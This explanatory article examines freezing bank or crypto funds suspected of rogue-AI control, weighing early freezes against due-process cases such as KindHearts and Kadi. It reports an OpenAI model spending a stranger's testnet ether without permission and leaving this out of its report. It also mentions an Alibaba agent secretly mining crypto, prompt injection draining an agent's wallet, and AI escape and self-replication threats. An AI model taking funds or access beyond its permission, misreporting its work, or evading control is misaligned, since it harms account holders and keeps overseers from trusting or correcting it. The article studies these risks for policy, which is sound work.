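# Freezing funds on suspicion of AI control: wrongful freezes and collateral harm

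## What freezing funds on suspicion of AI control means

Freezing funds on suspicion of AI control means stopping money from leaving a bank account or cryptocurrency address because a company or public authority suspects that a rogue AI controls the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) uses "rogue AI" for an AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. More precisely, a rogue AI pursues aims that no principal authorised, and neither its developer nor its operator controls it. A principal is the person or company that an AI acts for and that is responsible for it.

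Marino and Juels argue that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can, for practical purposes, acquire other resources, including the computing power it would need to run copies of itself. Cutting off its money is therefore an obvious way to contain it. But consumers and businesses also give money to AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, here including payments), and from outside, these agents can look like the system a freeze is meant to contain.

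One approach is to freeze funds early, on weak evidence, because the money may be gone by the time anyone has proof. Critics would require proof first, because most people hit by a hasty freeze may have done nothing wrong. A third approach is to rely less on freezes and require AI agents to identify themselves and work within limits.

### Freezes and the measures that resemble them

A freeze stops owners from using their money but doesn't take away their ownership. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes property it blocks as frozen but "not seized". The blocked person keeps title, but nobody may transfer or withdraw the property without OFAC's permission, and whoever holds it must report it within ten business days. People also use "freeze" for several other measures, whose effects on the customer differ considerably.

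| Measure | What happens to the money | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | It stays where it is; the owner keeps title but cannot move it | Bank, exchange, token issuer, court, government |
| Hold | The same, for a short fixed time | Usually a bank or exchange, while it checks a payment |
| Access block | Nothing; a piece of software cannot log in or pay, but the customer can | Bank, exchange or merchant |
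| Account closure | The balance ordinarily goes back to the customer, who must bank elsewhere | Bank or exchange |
| Seizure | The state takes possession | Law enforcement, normally with a court's authorisation |

The power to freeze cryptocurrency depends on the kind of token. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The big issuers, Circle and Tether, can stop their tokens from leaving an address by adding it to a deny-list. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can do this, and Marino and Juels point out that nobody can ordinarily freeze an account or reverse a payment on those networks. These coins can be frozen only at exchanges, where people swap crypto for ordinary money, and in custodial wallets, where a company keeps the user's keys.

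Courts get involved at different stages, depending on the method used. For a conventional seizure, American investigators typically have to show a link between the property and a crime and obtain a warrant. Mondaq's *The Legal Risks And Practical Considerations Of Digital Asset Blacklisting* describes a shorter route, in which investigators ask an issuer to freeze an address and the issuer agrees. Its writers say they have unlocked tens of millions of dollars in wrongly frozen funds. The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, requires issuers to keep the technical means to freeze addresses.

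Several of these measures were used in turn after the theft of about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether and Circle froze $2.7 billion soon afterwards, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack*. The US government asked a court on 6 November for a temporary order covering the part in Circle's stablecoin, over $1.1 billion, and got it on 12 November, two weeks after the theft. On 23 November it filed a forfeiture claim, which would transfer ownership. The filing is not a final confiscation, according to Financiarul's *SUA cer confiscarea a peste 1,1 miliarde de dolari în criptomonede blocate* (2026), which also gives these dates. A judge still has to decide who has a legitimate claim to the money.

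### How an AI agent comes to control money

*SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines an autonomous financial agent as software that is built on a large language model, holds assets or payment credentials, and carries out transactions without a person approving each one. The survey grades the autonomy of financial AI from 0 to 3. At level 0, the AI only advises. At level 1, it executes types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At level 2, it transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, it runs a whole portfolio, guided only by high-level goals. An AI's control of money is therefore a matter of degree, which is a separate question from whether that control is lawful.

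The simplest way for a customer to give an AI agent access to money is to share a banking username and password with it. The agent then logs in to the bank's website as that customer, with all of the customer's permissions. The bank may not have approved the tool, but a banking source told Reuters that nobody can automatically call the activity unauthorised if the account holder shared the login voluntarily (Gulf News, *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*).

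A delegated card or payment token lets the agent pay for things without giving it access to the whole account. The principal can cap the spending or revoke the credential. Personal assistants that put purchases on a user's credit card work in roughly this way.

Inside a company, an agent may act through the company's own systems. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* relayed in June 2025 that some banks' "digital employees" had company logins, and that BNY, a large American bank, used an agent to validate payment instructions. An agent that validates payments is part of the approval process, but it has less power than an agent with access to the company's account and authority to pay from it would have.

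The last route is a crypto wallet whose keys the agent holds. A private key is a secret number, and whoever has it can sign payments from the matching address. The network does not check who or what is signing. The exchange Coinbase offers a toolkit, AgentKit, for giving agents such wallets. It also started x402, a protocol that lets software pay in the middle of an ordinary web request. When the agent requests a data feed, for example, the server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. A similar system, the Machine Payments Protocol of the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, is already live, and Mao and colleagues judge it the most mature of those they examined.

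An institution can freeze money that an agent controls through a login, a card or a company account. If the agent holds the keys to a wallet, an institution can intervene only if the wallet contains stablecoins or the agent tries to cash out through an exchange.

### Why AI control alone is the wrong target

JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from acting in its customers' accounts. It has also begun piloting its own product, Smart Cash, which forecasts a user's cash flow and moves funds to where they earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The report calls Smart Cash a tool and does not call it an agent, but a rule that froze money simply because software decides where it goes would still apply to Smart Cash.

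People outside banks also use AI in this way. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of "AI power users" rely mainly on AI to manage their money. These users are enthusiasts, not theிgeneral public, and managing money with AI may mean only asking it questions. Even so, such use is common enough that AI involvement alone is a poor sign of danger.

A rogue AI differs from a legitimate agent in whether some principal authorised what it is doing and whether anyone can stop it. Losses alone do not show that an agent is rogue. Marino and Juels collect several mishaps in which an AI agent moved money it should not have moved. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had slipped commands into its input, so a human thief was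 in effect giving the orders. An agent that researchers at Alibaba were developing opened hidden network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so. Of the three, only the Alibaba agent begins to resemble an AI that gathers resources for itself, and its developers noticed what it was doing.

### The OpenAI test-wallet incident

The best-documented recent case of a model taking funds without permission is described in a report OpenAI published on 15 October 2026. On 26 June, an internal research model from the company's GPT-5.6 Sol family was assigned to update a crypto trading prototype and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there requires a fee in test ether. OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

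The model first tried services that hand out free test tokens, and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which are strings of words that unlock a wallet, and found one with enough tokens to cover the fees, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). In its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission to use the tokens and decided that it did, because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task, paid the fees from the stranger's wallet and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the episode three months later, on 25 September, in a review of earlier runs.

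The sums were trivial because test ether has little or no value outside testing. The model moved nothing to a wallet of its own, and the account only paid network fees, as The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) notes. The model was doing the task that OpenAI had set, not building up wealth for itself. "Rogue", the word in the headline, fits only in part, because a principal had approved the model's aim but not its means. OpenAI was worried that a model could "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". If the model had applied the same reasoning to real ether, it would have stolen from a real person.

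Sepolia ether has no issuer, so nobody could have frozen the address. If someone could have, the freeze would have affected the wallet's owner, whom Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* describes as still unidentified. The evidence that an AI was spending the money was in OpenAI's logs, which no bank or exchange would have seen.

### The four outcomes of a decision to freeze

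A bank that suspects a rogue AI controls an account can make two kinds of error. It can fail to freeze the money in time when a rogue AI does control it, which is a miss, or freeze the money when no rogue AI controls it, which is a wrongful freeze. Victims of wrongful freezes may not have used AI at all. A person who makes many fast, regular payments might look automated. A human fraudster might too, and although there could be other good reasons to freeze the fraudster's account, the bank would still have been wrong about the AI.

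How often each outcome occurs depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of all screened accounts that a rogue AI really controls. Precision is the share of flagged or frozen accounts that a rogue AI really controls. Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the detector. When rogue-controlled accounts are extremely rare, even a detector that seldom errs can flag more innocent accounts than rogue-controlled ones, because it screens so many more innocent accounts. The base rate today is unknown and presumably very small.

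The companies that can observe an agent most closely also face both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a system that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions, warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag does not establish that the agent went against instructions. That monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, whereas a bank ordinarily sees only logins and payments.

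### Whether such a freeze has yet happened

No public authority appears to have frozen funds on the stated ground that an AI controlled them, at least in any case reported by late November 2026. Sealed orders and unannounced decisions by banks would not appear in the news, so the lack of reports suggests but does not prove that no such freeze has happened. Several large US banks blocked access by outside agents in October 2026, but customers could still use their money.

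In the nearest official case, the FBI seized about $680,000 and 481 BNB, a cryptocurrency, from accounts at the exchange OKX on 15 May 2023. According to the Justice Department's *United States returns over 680000 stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture*, an unidentified "bot operator" held funds stolen from the crypto company SafeMoon and extorted the company, and the seizure recovered roughly half of what the operator had extorted. The government never learned who the operator was, but it did not need to, because its case rested on the theft and extortion, and the forfeiture procedure let any claimant contest it in court.

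The SafeMoon case suggests that existing law already covers much of what a rogue AI might do. If an AI steals money, investigators can pursue the money as stolen, whoever or whatever controls it. Suspicion of AI control would matter as a separate reason to freeze funds mainly when the funds had a lawful source. Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a crypto wallet, promoted a joke token it owned, and its holding grew to more than $1 million. It was not a rogue AI, but if an AI made money the same way and then escaped its operator's control, there would be no theft to justify a freeze. A bank might still object to a false name on the account. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason to freeze the funds under the seizure procedure that Mondaq describes or under OFAC's categories of blocked persons, which cover designated persons, certain foreign governments and entities that blocked persons own.

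## The case for freezing early on weak evidence

Existing law gives a bank little reason to freeze money that an escaped AI has earned lawfully. Because of that gap, the argument goes, a bank or public authority that suspects a rogue AI controls an account should freeze the money first and look for proof afterwards. Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none of them has made all of it.

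### Money as a control point

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), Peter Denton of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division sets out why payments would be a good place to control AI. The piece appeared on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, where authors give their own views and not necessarily the Bank's.

Denton starts from the problem that an AI running on cloud services in several countries often has no single physical off-switch. Governments have tried to control AI development through the advanced chips needed to train large models. Chips suit this purpose because few companies supply them, and because a government can detect them, count them and deny people access to them. Denton argues that payments have the same four properties. A regulator can measure and cap financial activity, which is concentrated in a fairly small number of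 banks, card networks and payment systems. Those institutions can detect transactions, and they can exclude a customer by refusing to process them. Banks already use these powers against money launderers and people under sanctions. Denton thinks enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

Denton writes that if AI agents come to depend on companies such as Visa and Stripe, withdrawing their access could work as a "kill switch". He suggests, among other rules, registering the wallets that agents control, capping what those wallets can spend and flagging unusual activity. His closest suggestion to a freeze is a set of "pre-positioned denial of service powers" for high-risk situations. Preparing them in advance would save time in an emergency, because banks and officials would already know who could give the order. Denton thinks a central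 bank could hold these powers where financial stability was at risk, or a new authority for AI agents could. But denying service might only block an agent's access without freezing its funds. He also doesn't specify how much evidence anyone would need before using the powers.

### The argument step by step

Together with other writers' warnings about loss of control, Denton's proposal supports the following argument:

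1. Money lets a rogue AI buy computing power and hire people.
2. The AI can move its money faster than anyone can gather proof that it controls the account.
3. Missing a rogue AI may do irreversible harm, whereas a bank can lift a mistaken freeze.
4. Banks, exchanges and governments should therefore freeze money on suspicion, without waiting for proof.

Freezing an account that is probably innocent can make sense if failing to freeze an AI-controlled account would do far more harm than a wrongful freeze. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false, because staying in a real fire would be much worse than standing outside for ten minutes. How weak the evidence for a freeze may be depends on the ratio of the two harms.

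The argument also assumes that the suspicion is better than guesswork, since freezing accounts at random would almost never catch a rogue AI. And it assumes that the freeze would cover enough of the AI's money to hinder it.

### What money does for a rogue AI

There is good evidence that money would be useful to a rogue AI. Denton points out that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. He adds that an AI could buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertisements that change how people see AI. Researchers also consider money when they test models for dangerous abilities. Marino and Juels note that some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

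AI agents can also earn their own upkeep. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own crypto wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Some survived in the market and others died out. The system runs on a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor where an agent can keep its private keys secret even from the person who deployed it. People set up Spore.fun, so its agents hadn't escaped from anyone, but the project shows that an agent's survival can depend on its income.

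The most direct warning about such agents comes from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from IC3, an academic consortium that studies cryptocurrencies. The survey uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape and copy itself. Allen and colleagues fear that it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. They also expect that agents with very different goals would tend to gather resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal.

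According to the same survey, current models have copied themselves within a single machine, but copying themselves onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". Models managed many of the separate steps, such as starting cloud servers and writing self-spreading programs, but they couldn't complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity checks. This weakens the case for freezing, because it suggests that an escaped AI with plenty of money might still fail to rent a server.

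These limits may not last. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in June 2026 that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024 (*Agents of change*). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have already broken into other computers and copied themselves, so "out of reach" may be too strong. But if rogue AIs spread mainly by hacking, they will be more dangerous, and freezing their money will do less to stop them because they won't have to pay for the computers they break into.

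*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that money is essential. It lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and electrical power. Finance isn't on the list, although Gruetzemacher expects that a sophisticated rogue AI might control some money. Denton's claim that an AI without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" is therefore an assumption, which he limits to today's economy. The evidence supports the weaker claim that losing their money would slow down many rogue AIs.

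### Whether a freeze would reach the money

An AI that holds cryptocurrency may be outside the reach of banks, but Denton argues that it would have to convert its crypto somewhere, because most hiring and purchasing still involves the regulated financial system. He adds that even decentralised networks tend to concentrate around a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which can act as control points.

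Allen and colleagues provide some support for this. They find that payments over x402 and similar protocols overwhelmingly use stablecoins, whose steady value makes them convenient for agents. The most convenient form of crypto for an agent is therefore often one that a company can freeze.

However, an AI could plan around these controls. Marino and Juels describe how crypto users already avoid them by choosing exchanges or stablecoins with lax identity checks, or by using mixers, which hide where coins came from. They add that as more people accept stablecoins directly, users may have less need for exchanges. A freeze would work best against an AI that hadn't prepared for one, but the most capable systems, which would justify the most urgent action, are the most likely to have prepared.

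### Speed and early warning

The case for freezing funds before there is proof depends partly on how poor the warning would be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, finds that governments and developers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with limited outside checks. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and people can modify openly available models with little oversight. The RAND researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

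The test-wallet incident supports the concern about late detection, since OpenAI took three months to discover it, even with logs of the model's reasoning.

Poor early warning is a reason to act before there is proof, but it also makes suspicion less reliable. If experts can't agree on what a loss of control looks like from inside an AI company, a bank's alert about unusual payments is even weaker evidence. Somani and colleagues want rapid, flexible containment measures, but they also want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Their main recommendations don't include freezing funds.

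Gruetzemacher gives a more specific reason for acting quickly. He describes a scenario in which a capable AI has escaped but, for a short period, still depends on computers and networks that people can identify and has not yet spread copies or built backups. Stopping the AI would be easiest then, but investigators would also have had the least time to collect evidence. He adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. If he is right, an authority that insists on proof may always act after the best opportunity has passed. However, nobody has yet observed an AI going through such a period and then becoming impossible to stop.

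Money can move faster than courts do. In the Binance case, the court order covering the funds in Circle's stablecoin came two weeks after the theft. If the issuers had waited for it, the thieves would have had those two weeks to move the money. This analogy from human crime supports only part of the argument, because the theft was clear and the issuers could act quickly on strong evidence. With a suspected rogue AI, there might be no evidence of a crime at all. No public authority appears to have tried to prove that an AI controls an account, so how long that would take is unknown.

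There may also be more warning than the argument assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ranks warning signs by severity. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, level 3 involves consistent patterns across several uses, and level 5 is a fundamental failure of the means of control. If events follow that order, investigators could gather evidence about a model well before it became unmanageable. Individual payments can still clear in seconds, so the money in one of the model's accounts could disappear in an afternoon even if the danger had built up over months. In that case, the earlier evidence could help a bank decide how seriously to take a new alert.

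### Which mistakes can be reversed

Blockchain transfers are ordinarily final, and if an AI has used the money to copy itself, recovering the payment wouldn't remove the copies. So it is reasonable to think that some failures to freeze an AI's funds could never be undone. But the case for freezing early also depends on a catastrophic miss being likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh all the mistaken freezes made to avoid it. No one has measured how likely such a miss is. Many misses might do little damage. For example, an escaped AI with $200 might rent a server for a few weeks and then run out of money.

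Calling a freeze reversible can mean that the policy can be undone or that the harm to the customer can be. Denton claims only that the policy can be undone. He uses the term "reversible unhobbling" for giving AI systems revocable access to useful tools, such as payments. If fears about AI agents turn out to be overstated, he writes, the controls "may be scaled back". A government could repeal such rules, but that wouldn't help a shop owner who had missed payroll while her bank held her money, and getting the balance back might not repair the damage.

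Denton wants to protect people's control of their own finances, so he proposes a two-tier financial system that restricts only AI agents. For this to work, banks would have to know which accounts belong in which tier. A rogue AI would have a strong reason not to register as an AI, and Denton himself expects human and AI activity to become harder to distinguish as people delegate more decisions.

Lifting a freeze also takes evidence. Against an AI that is resisting human control, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that people authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Ending them too early would leave people facing the same threat again. He recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as an unintended chain reaction among many AI systems. Circuit breakers are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices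 fall too fast.

A bank that freezes an account now may struggle to correct a mistake later. If it can't prove that an AI controls the account, it may also be unable to prove that an AI doesn't, and an innocent customer could wait a long time for a decision. A short hold would limit the harm, because the money would become available again on a fixed date unless the bank found something. But if a rogue AI did control the account and the bank couldn't show it in time, the AI would get its money back. A short hold is still easier to defend than an open-ended freeze on the same weak evidence, because it gives investigators time without making the customer wait indefinitely.

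### How far the writers would go

Denton ends by suggesting that the first step may be to find ways of learning how AI agents use the financial system. He wants the power to cut them off to be available, but he does not go so far as to recommend that banks freeze accounts on weak evidence now.

Allen and colleagues come closer to recommending action before proof. They argue that a bad reputation is little protection against a harmful agent, because the agent acquires it only after doing harm, and nobody can reverse its blockchain payments. They suggest spending caps, limits on the rate of transactions, and circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. These circuit breakers can trip without proof that the agent has escaped, but they work only where someone has built them into the systems the agent uses.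 Allen and colleagues propose them for blockchain agents in general, and leave open how to detect and shut down unstoppable ones.

Gruetzemacher supports preparing automatic measures in advance, but warns against using them for the most drastic steps, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm would do so much damage. Freezing one account is far less drastic, but his warning would matter more if an automatic rule froze thousands at once.

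Breeden has raised the possibility of "kill switches" in financial markets. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank and its partners are considering whether markets need controls to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. A market-wide halt affects every trader, so nobody has to decide which accounts an AI controls. Anadolu Agency reports that the proposed US AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 is aimed at developers' AI systems rather than customers' money, and would require any emergency order to be proportionate to the danger.

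## The case for requiring proof before a freeze

The main objection to freezing funds on suspicion is that even a brief freeze takes away the use of someone's property before anyone has shown that the owner did anything wrong. The objection is especially strong when the suspicion is only that an AI agent controls the funds, because letting software handle money is not wrongdoing.

Courts and civil-liberties groups developed the argument for requiring proof before a freeze in disputes over terrorism sanctions and money laundering. In a leading dispute that began in 2006, OFAC froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity. According to the ACLU's *Court Rules Government's Freeze Of Charity's Assets Unconstitutional*, a lawyer for KindHearts complained that the government ignored the charity's submissions and requests for reasons. No court appears to have ruled on a freeze for suspected AI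 control, so any implications for AI agents are inferred from these disputes.

"Proof first" is a loose label, since British and American authorities can freeze money on much less than proof. The practical disagreement is over how much evidence they should need, who should check it and how soon the owner should get a hearing.

### Legal standards for a freeze

The table lists the main British and American routes to a freeze, roughly from the least evidence to the most.

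| Route | Evidence needed | Who decides | How long it lasts | How the owner can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US block during an investigation | No stated level | OFAC | No fixed limit | Letter to OFAC, then federal court |
| UK waiting period after a bank's report | The bank suspects that the money comes from crime | The bank, then police or customs | Seven working days, then 31 days if officials refuse consent; a court can add up to 186 | Very little scope at first; later, when officials ask a court for more time |
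| UK account freezing order | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from unlawful conduct, or that a person intends to use it for such conduct | Magistrates' court (in Scotland, the sheriff) | Up to two years | Anyone affected can ask the court to change or lift it |
| US sanctions listing | Reason to believe that the owner meets the listing criteria | OFAC | Until OFAC removes the listing | Request to OFAC, then federal court |
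| English freezing injunction | A good arguable case, and a real risk that the defendant will put assets out of reach | A judge, at a claimant's request | Usually until trial or a further order | A hearing with both sides, soon after the order |
| US seizure warrant | Probable cause to connect the property with a crime | A judge | Usually until the forfeiture case ends | Claim in the forfeiture case |

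The freezing power that requires the least proof comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 American law that lets the president freeze assets after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In October 2001 Congress amended it so that the Treasury could freeze an organisation's assets while still investigating whether to put it on a sanctions list. In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Timothy Geithner* (2009), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the government argued that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, needed a "reasonable basis to suspect" the organisation. Judge James Carr found that neither the statute nor the president's order required this or any other level of suspicion.

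In Britain, a bank that handles money it suspects is criminal risks committing an offence, and the suspicion can be slight. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006) concerned a woman whose husband managed coffee bars and had the wages of "ghost workers" paid into her accounts. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would count as suspicion. The appeal judges thought that wording could mislead, and held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the person needn't have reasonable grounds. The court was interpreting an older statute, but it noted that the current one, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, also uses "suspects" on its own in places.

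A bank that suspects money came from crime can protect itself by reporting it and asking officials for consent to go ahead with the transaction. Under section 335 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the bank may treat seven working days of silence as consent. If officials refuse within that time, it must wait another 31 days. Section 336A lets a court extend the wait by up to 31 days at a time, and repeated extensions could keep the customer from the money for about seven months after the refusal. Before granting an extension, the court must be satisfied that investigators are working diligently, that they need more time and that the extension is reasonable. It doesn't have to make a separate finding that the money probably came from crime.

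The customer can do little in the first weeks. *The relationship between AFFOs and moratorium* (2021), by the London barristers' chambers 5SAH, says there is no way to challenge the initial wait. *Money laundering*, an article for banks, reports a Court of Appeal ruling that courts should not intervene during that time. The customer has some protection in principle. According to New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007), the responsible agency must have a good reason for withholding consent and must give consent once that reason no longer applies. But a customer who doesn't know what the bank reported may struggle to show that it no longer applies.

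An account freezing order requires more, because the officer's suspicion must rest on grounds that a court can examine. The money must be at least £1,000, and a senior officer must make or authorise the application. 2 Hare Court (2026), another set of barristers, describes the main target as property obtained through unlawful conduct, or property that represents it. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the court can make the order without warning the owner if a warning would endanger later attempts to confiscate the money. It can also let the owner use enough of the money to meet living expenses or carry on a business. A company with a suspect AI agent could therefore be allowed to keep paying wages while investigators look into the agent.

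English freezing injunctions protect private claimants, who must show a good arguable case. Such a case must be more than barely capable of serious argument, but it needn't have a better than even chance of success. The claimant must also show a real risk that the defendant will dissipate the assets by hiding them, spending them or moving them out of reach. Judges often grant these orders without notice, but the claimant must disclose the weaknesses in its own case and ordinarily has to promise compensation if the order proves wrong. In fraud cases, judges have frozen the assets of "persons unknown", so a victim can act before finding out who holds the money.

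Probable cause is the strictest of these standards but still falls well short of proof. The US Supreme Court has described it as a "fair probability". The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, ordinarily requires officials to show a judge probable cause and obtain a warrant before they seize property.

### What courts have required by way of reasons, notice and review

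The case of the charity KindHearts shows the harm a freeze can do when officials need no particular evidence and face no deadline. On 19 February 2006, OFAC froze all the charity's assets, including about $1 million in bank accounts, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. The charity's lawyer objected in April and heard nothing for more than a year. In June 2007 the charity sent a 28-page response with 1,369 pages of evidence, in which it tried to guess OFAC's concerns. OFAC said it had misplaced this submission. OFAC also refused for over two years to let the charity pay its lawyers from the frozen money.

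Carr ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, even though KindHearts still owned the money. Courts had already treated holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes as a seizure, so an indefinite freeze on everything an organisation owned had to be one too. OFAC therefore needed a warrant based on probable cause. JURIST's *KindHearts ruling exposed* (2009) reports that the charity was also entitled to specific allegations, such as roughly how much money it had supposedly given illegally and to whom, and that Carr criticised a 30-month delay in handing over the unclassified evidence. In May 2010 he ordered the government to show probable cause for the freeze it had already imposed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*.

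The ruling has limits. Carr rejected the claim that freezing assets during an investigation always violates due process, according to the court filing on Justia. He was a trial judge, so his decision doesn't bind other courts. Two earlier rulings in Washington had held that sanctions freezes were not seizures.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit came closer to Carr's view in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), which concerned a charity in Oregon. The Charity & Security Network reports that the court treated the freeze as a Fourth Amendment seizure. According to the judges' own summary, reproduced by Lawfare, the court allowed OFAC to rely on classified evidence. But it found that OFAC had violated due process by failing to give adequate notice and a meaningful chance to respond, and by not reducing the effect of the secrecy, for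 example with an unclassified summary.

The charity gained little from winning that point. The judges also found substantial evidence for the listing and, according to a letter from the US Department of Justice, held that the due-process violation was harmless. The owner of a frozen account could likewise prove that officials gave no proper reasons and still not get the money back.

In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze on his assets in 2008 because the EU had neither told him the evidence against him nor given him a chance to answer it. The court accepted that the EU could not warn him before the first freeze, since he might have moved the money, and it left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU listed him again,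 and in 2013 the court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. If the owner challenges the reasons, the authority has to support them, and the owner doesn't have to disprove them.

That last rule would matter a great deal to someone accused of fronting for an AI, because it is hard to prove that no AI controls an account. Under Kadi's standard, the authority would have to produce evidence that one does. KindHearts and Al Haramain suggest that the notice would also have to say more than "our system detected AI activity". It might identify the payments and explain why they suggested that no person was in charge. If a full explanation could teach a rogue AI how to avoid detection, a summary without the most sensitive details, like the one in Al Haramain, would be a reasonable compromise.

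### Mathews v. Eldridge and the flagged purchasing agent

American courts often decide how much procedure due process requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
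2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, so the test doesn't always lead to a hearing first.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to order timber and pay suppliers. One night the agent pays six new suppliers within a minute. A monitoring system flags the account, and the government considers freezing it.

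The company has a strong private interest in the account because it uses the money for wages, rent and materials. In KindHearts, Carr gave weight to the charity's similar interest in having access to its money and staying in operation.

The risk of a mistake is also high. Six fast payments are weak evidence of whether anyone authorised them. An investigator who phoned the company could learn who had set up the agent, ask for the invoices and have the managers switch the agent off. If they could, that would be good evidence that it isn't rogue. The call wouldn't be proof, since a rogue AI might hire someone to pose as a manager, but a visit or a check with the suppliers would make that deception harder.

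The government's interest could be very strong if the AI was about to buy computing power and copy itself. But one phone call takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. Making the calls would be a much heavier burden if the system flagged 10,000 accounts in one night.

The test favours contacting an established company with reachable managers before the freeze, or within hours after it at the latest. If nobody can find the account holder, trying to give notice achieves much less, and the argument for freezing first is stronger.

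Due process limits what governments may do, so it mostly doesn't apply when a bank or stablecoin issuer freezes money on its own initiative. The customer would have to rely on contract and consumer law. A rule requiring evidence before a judge would therefore miss many freezes, including those that issuers make voluntarily at investigators' request, unless it also covered private companies or at least those requests.

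### AI control as a missing legal category

Under every standard in the table, the decision to freeze funds depends on something other than AI control, such as a crime, a private claim or a person who belongs on a sanctions list. This matters mainly for money that a rogue AI has earned lawfully.

The British rules would be awkward to apply to money an AI earned lawfully. Such earnings are not the proceeds of crime, so an officer seeking an account freezing order would have to show reasonable grounds to suspect that the money "is intended by any person for use in unlawful conduct". An AI is not a legal person, so the phrase, read literally, might not cover an AI's own plan to commit a crime unless a human shared it. A court might read the wording more broadly, but none seems to have considered the question.

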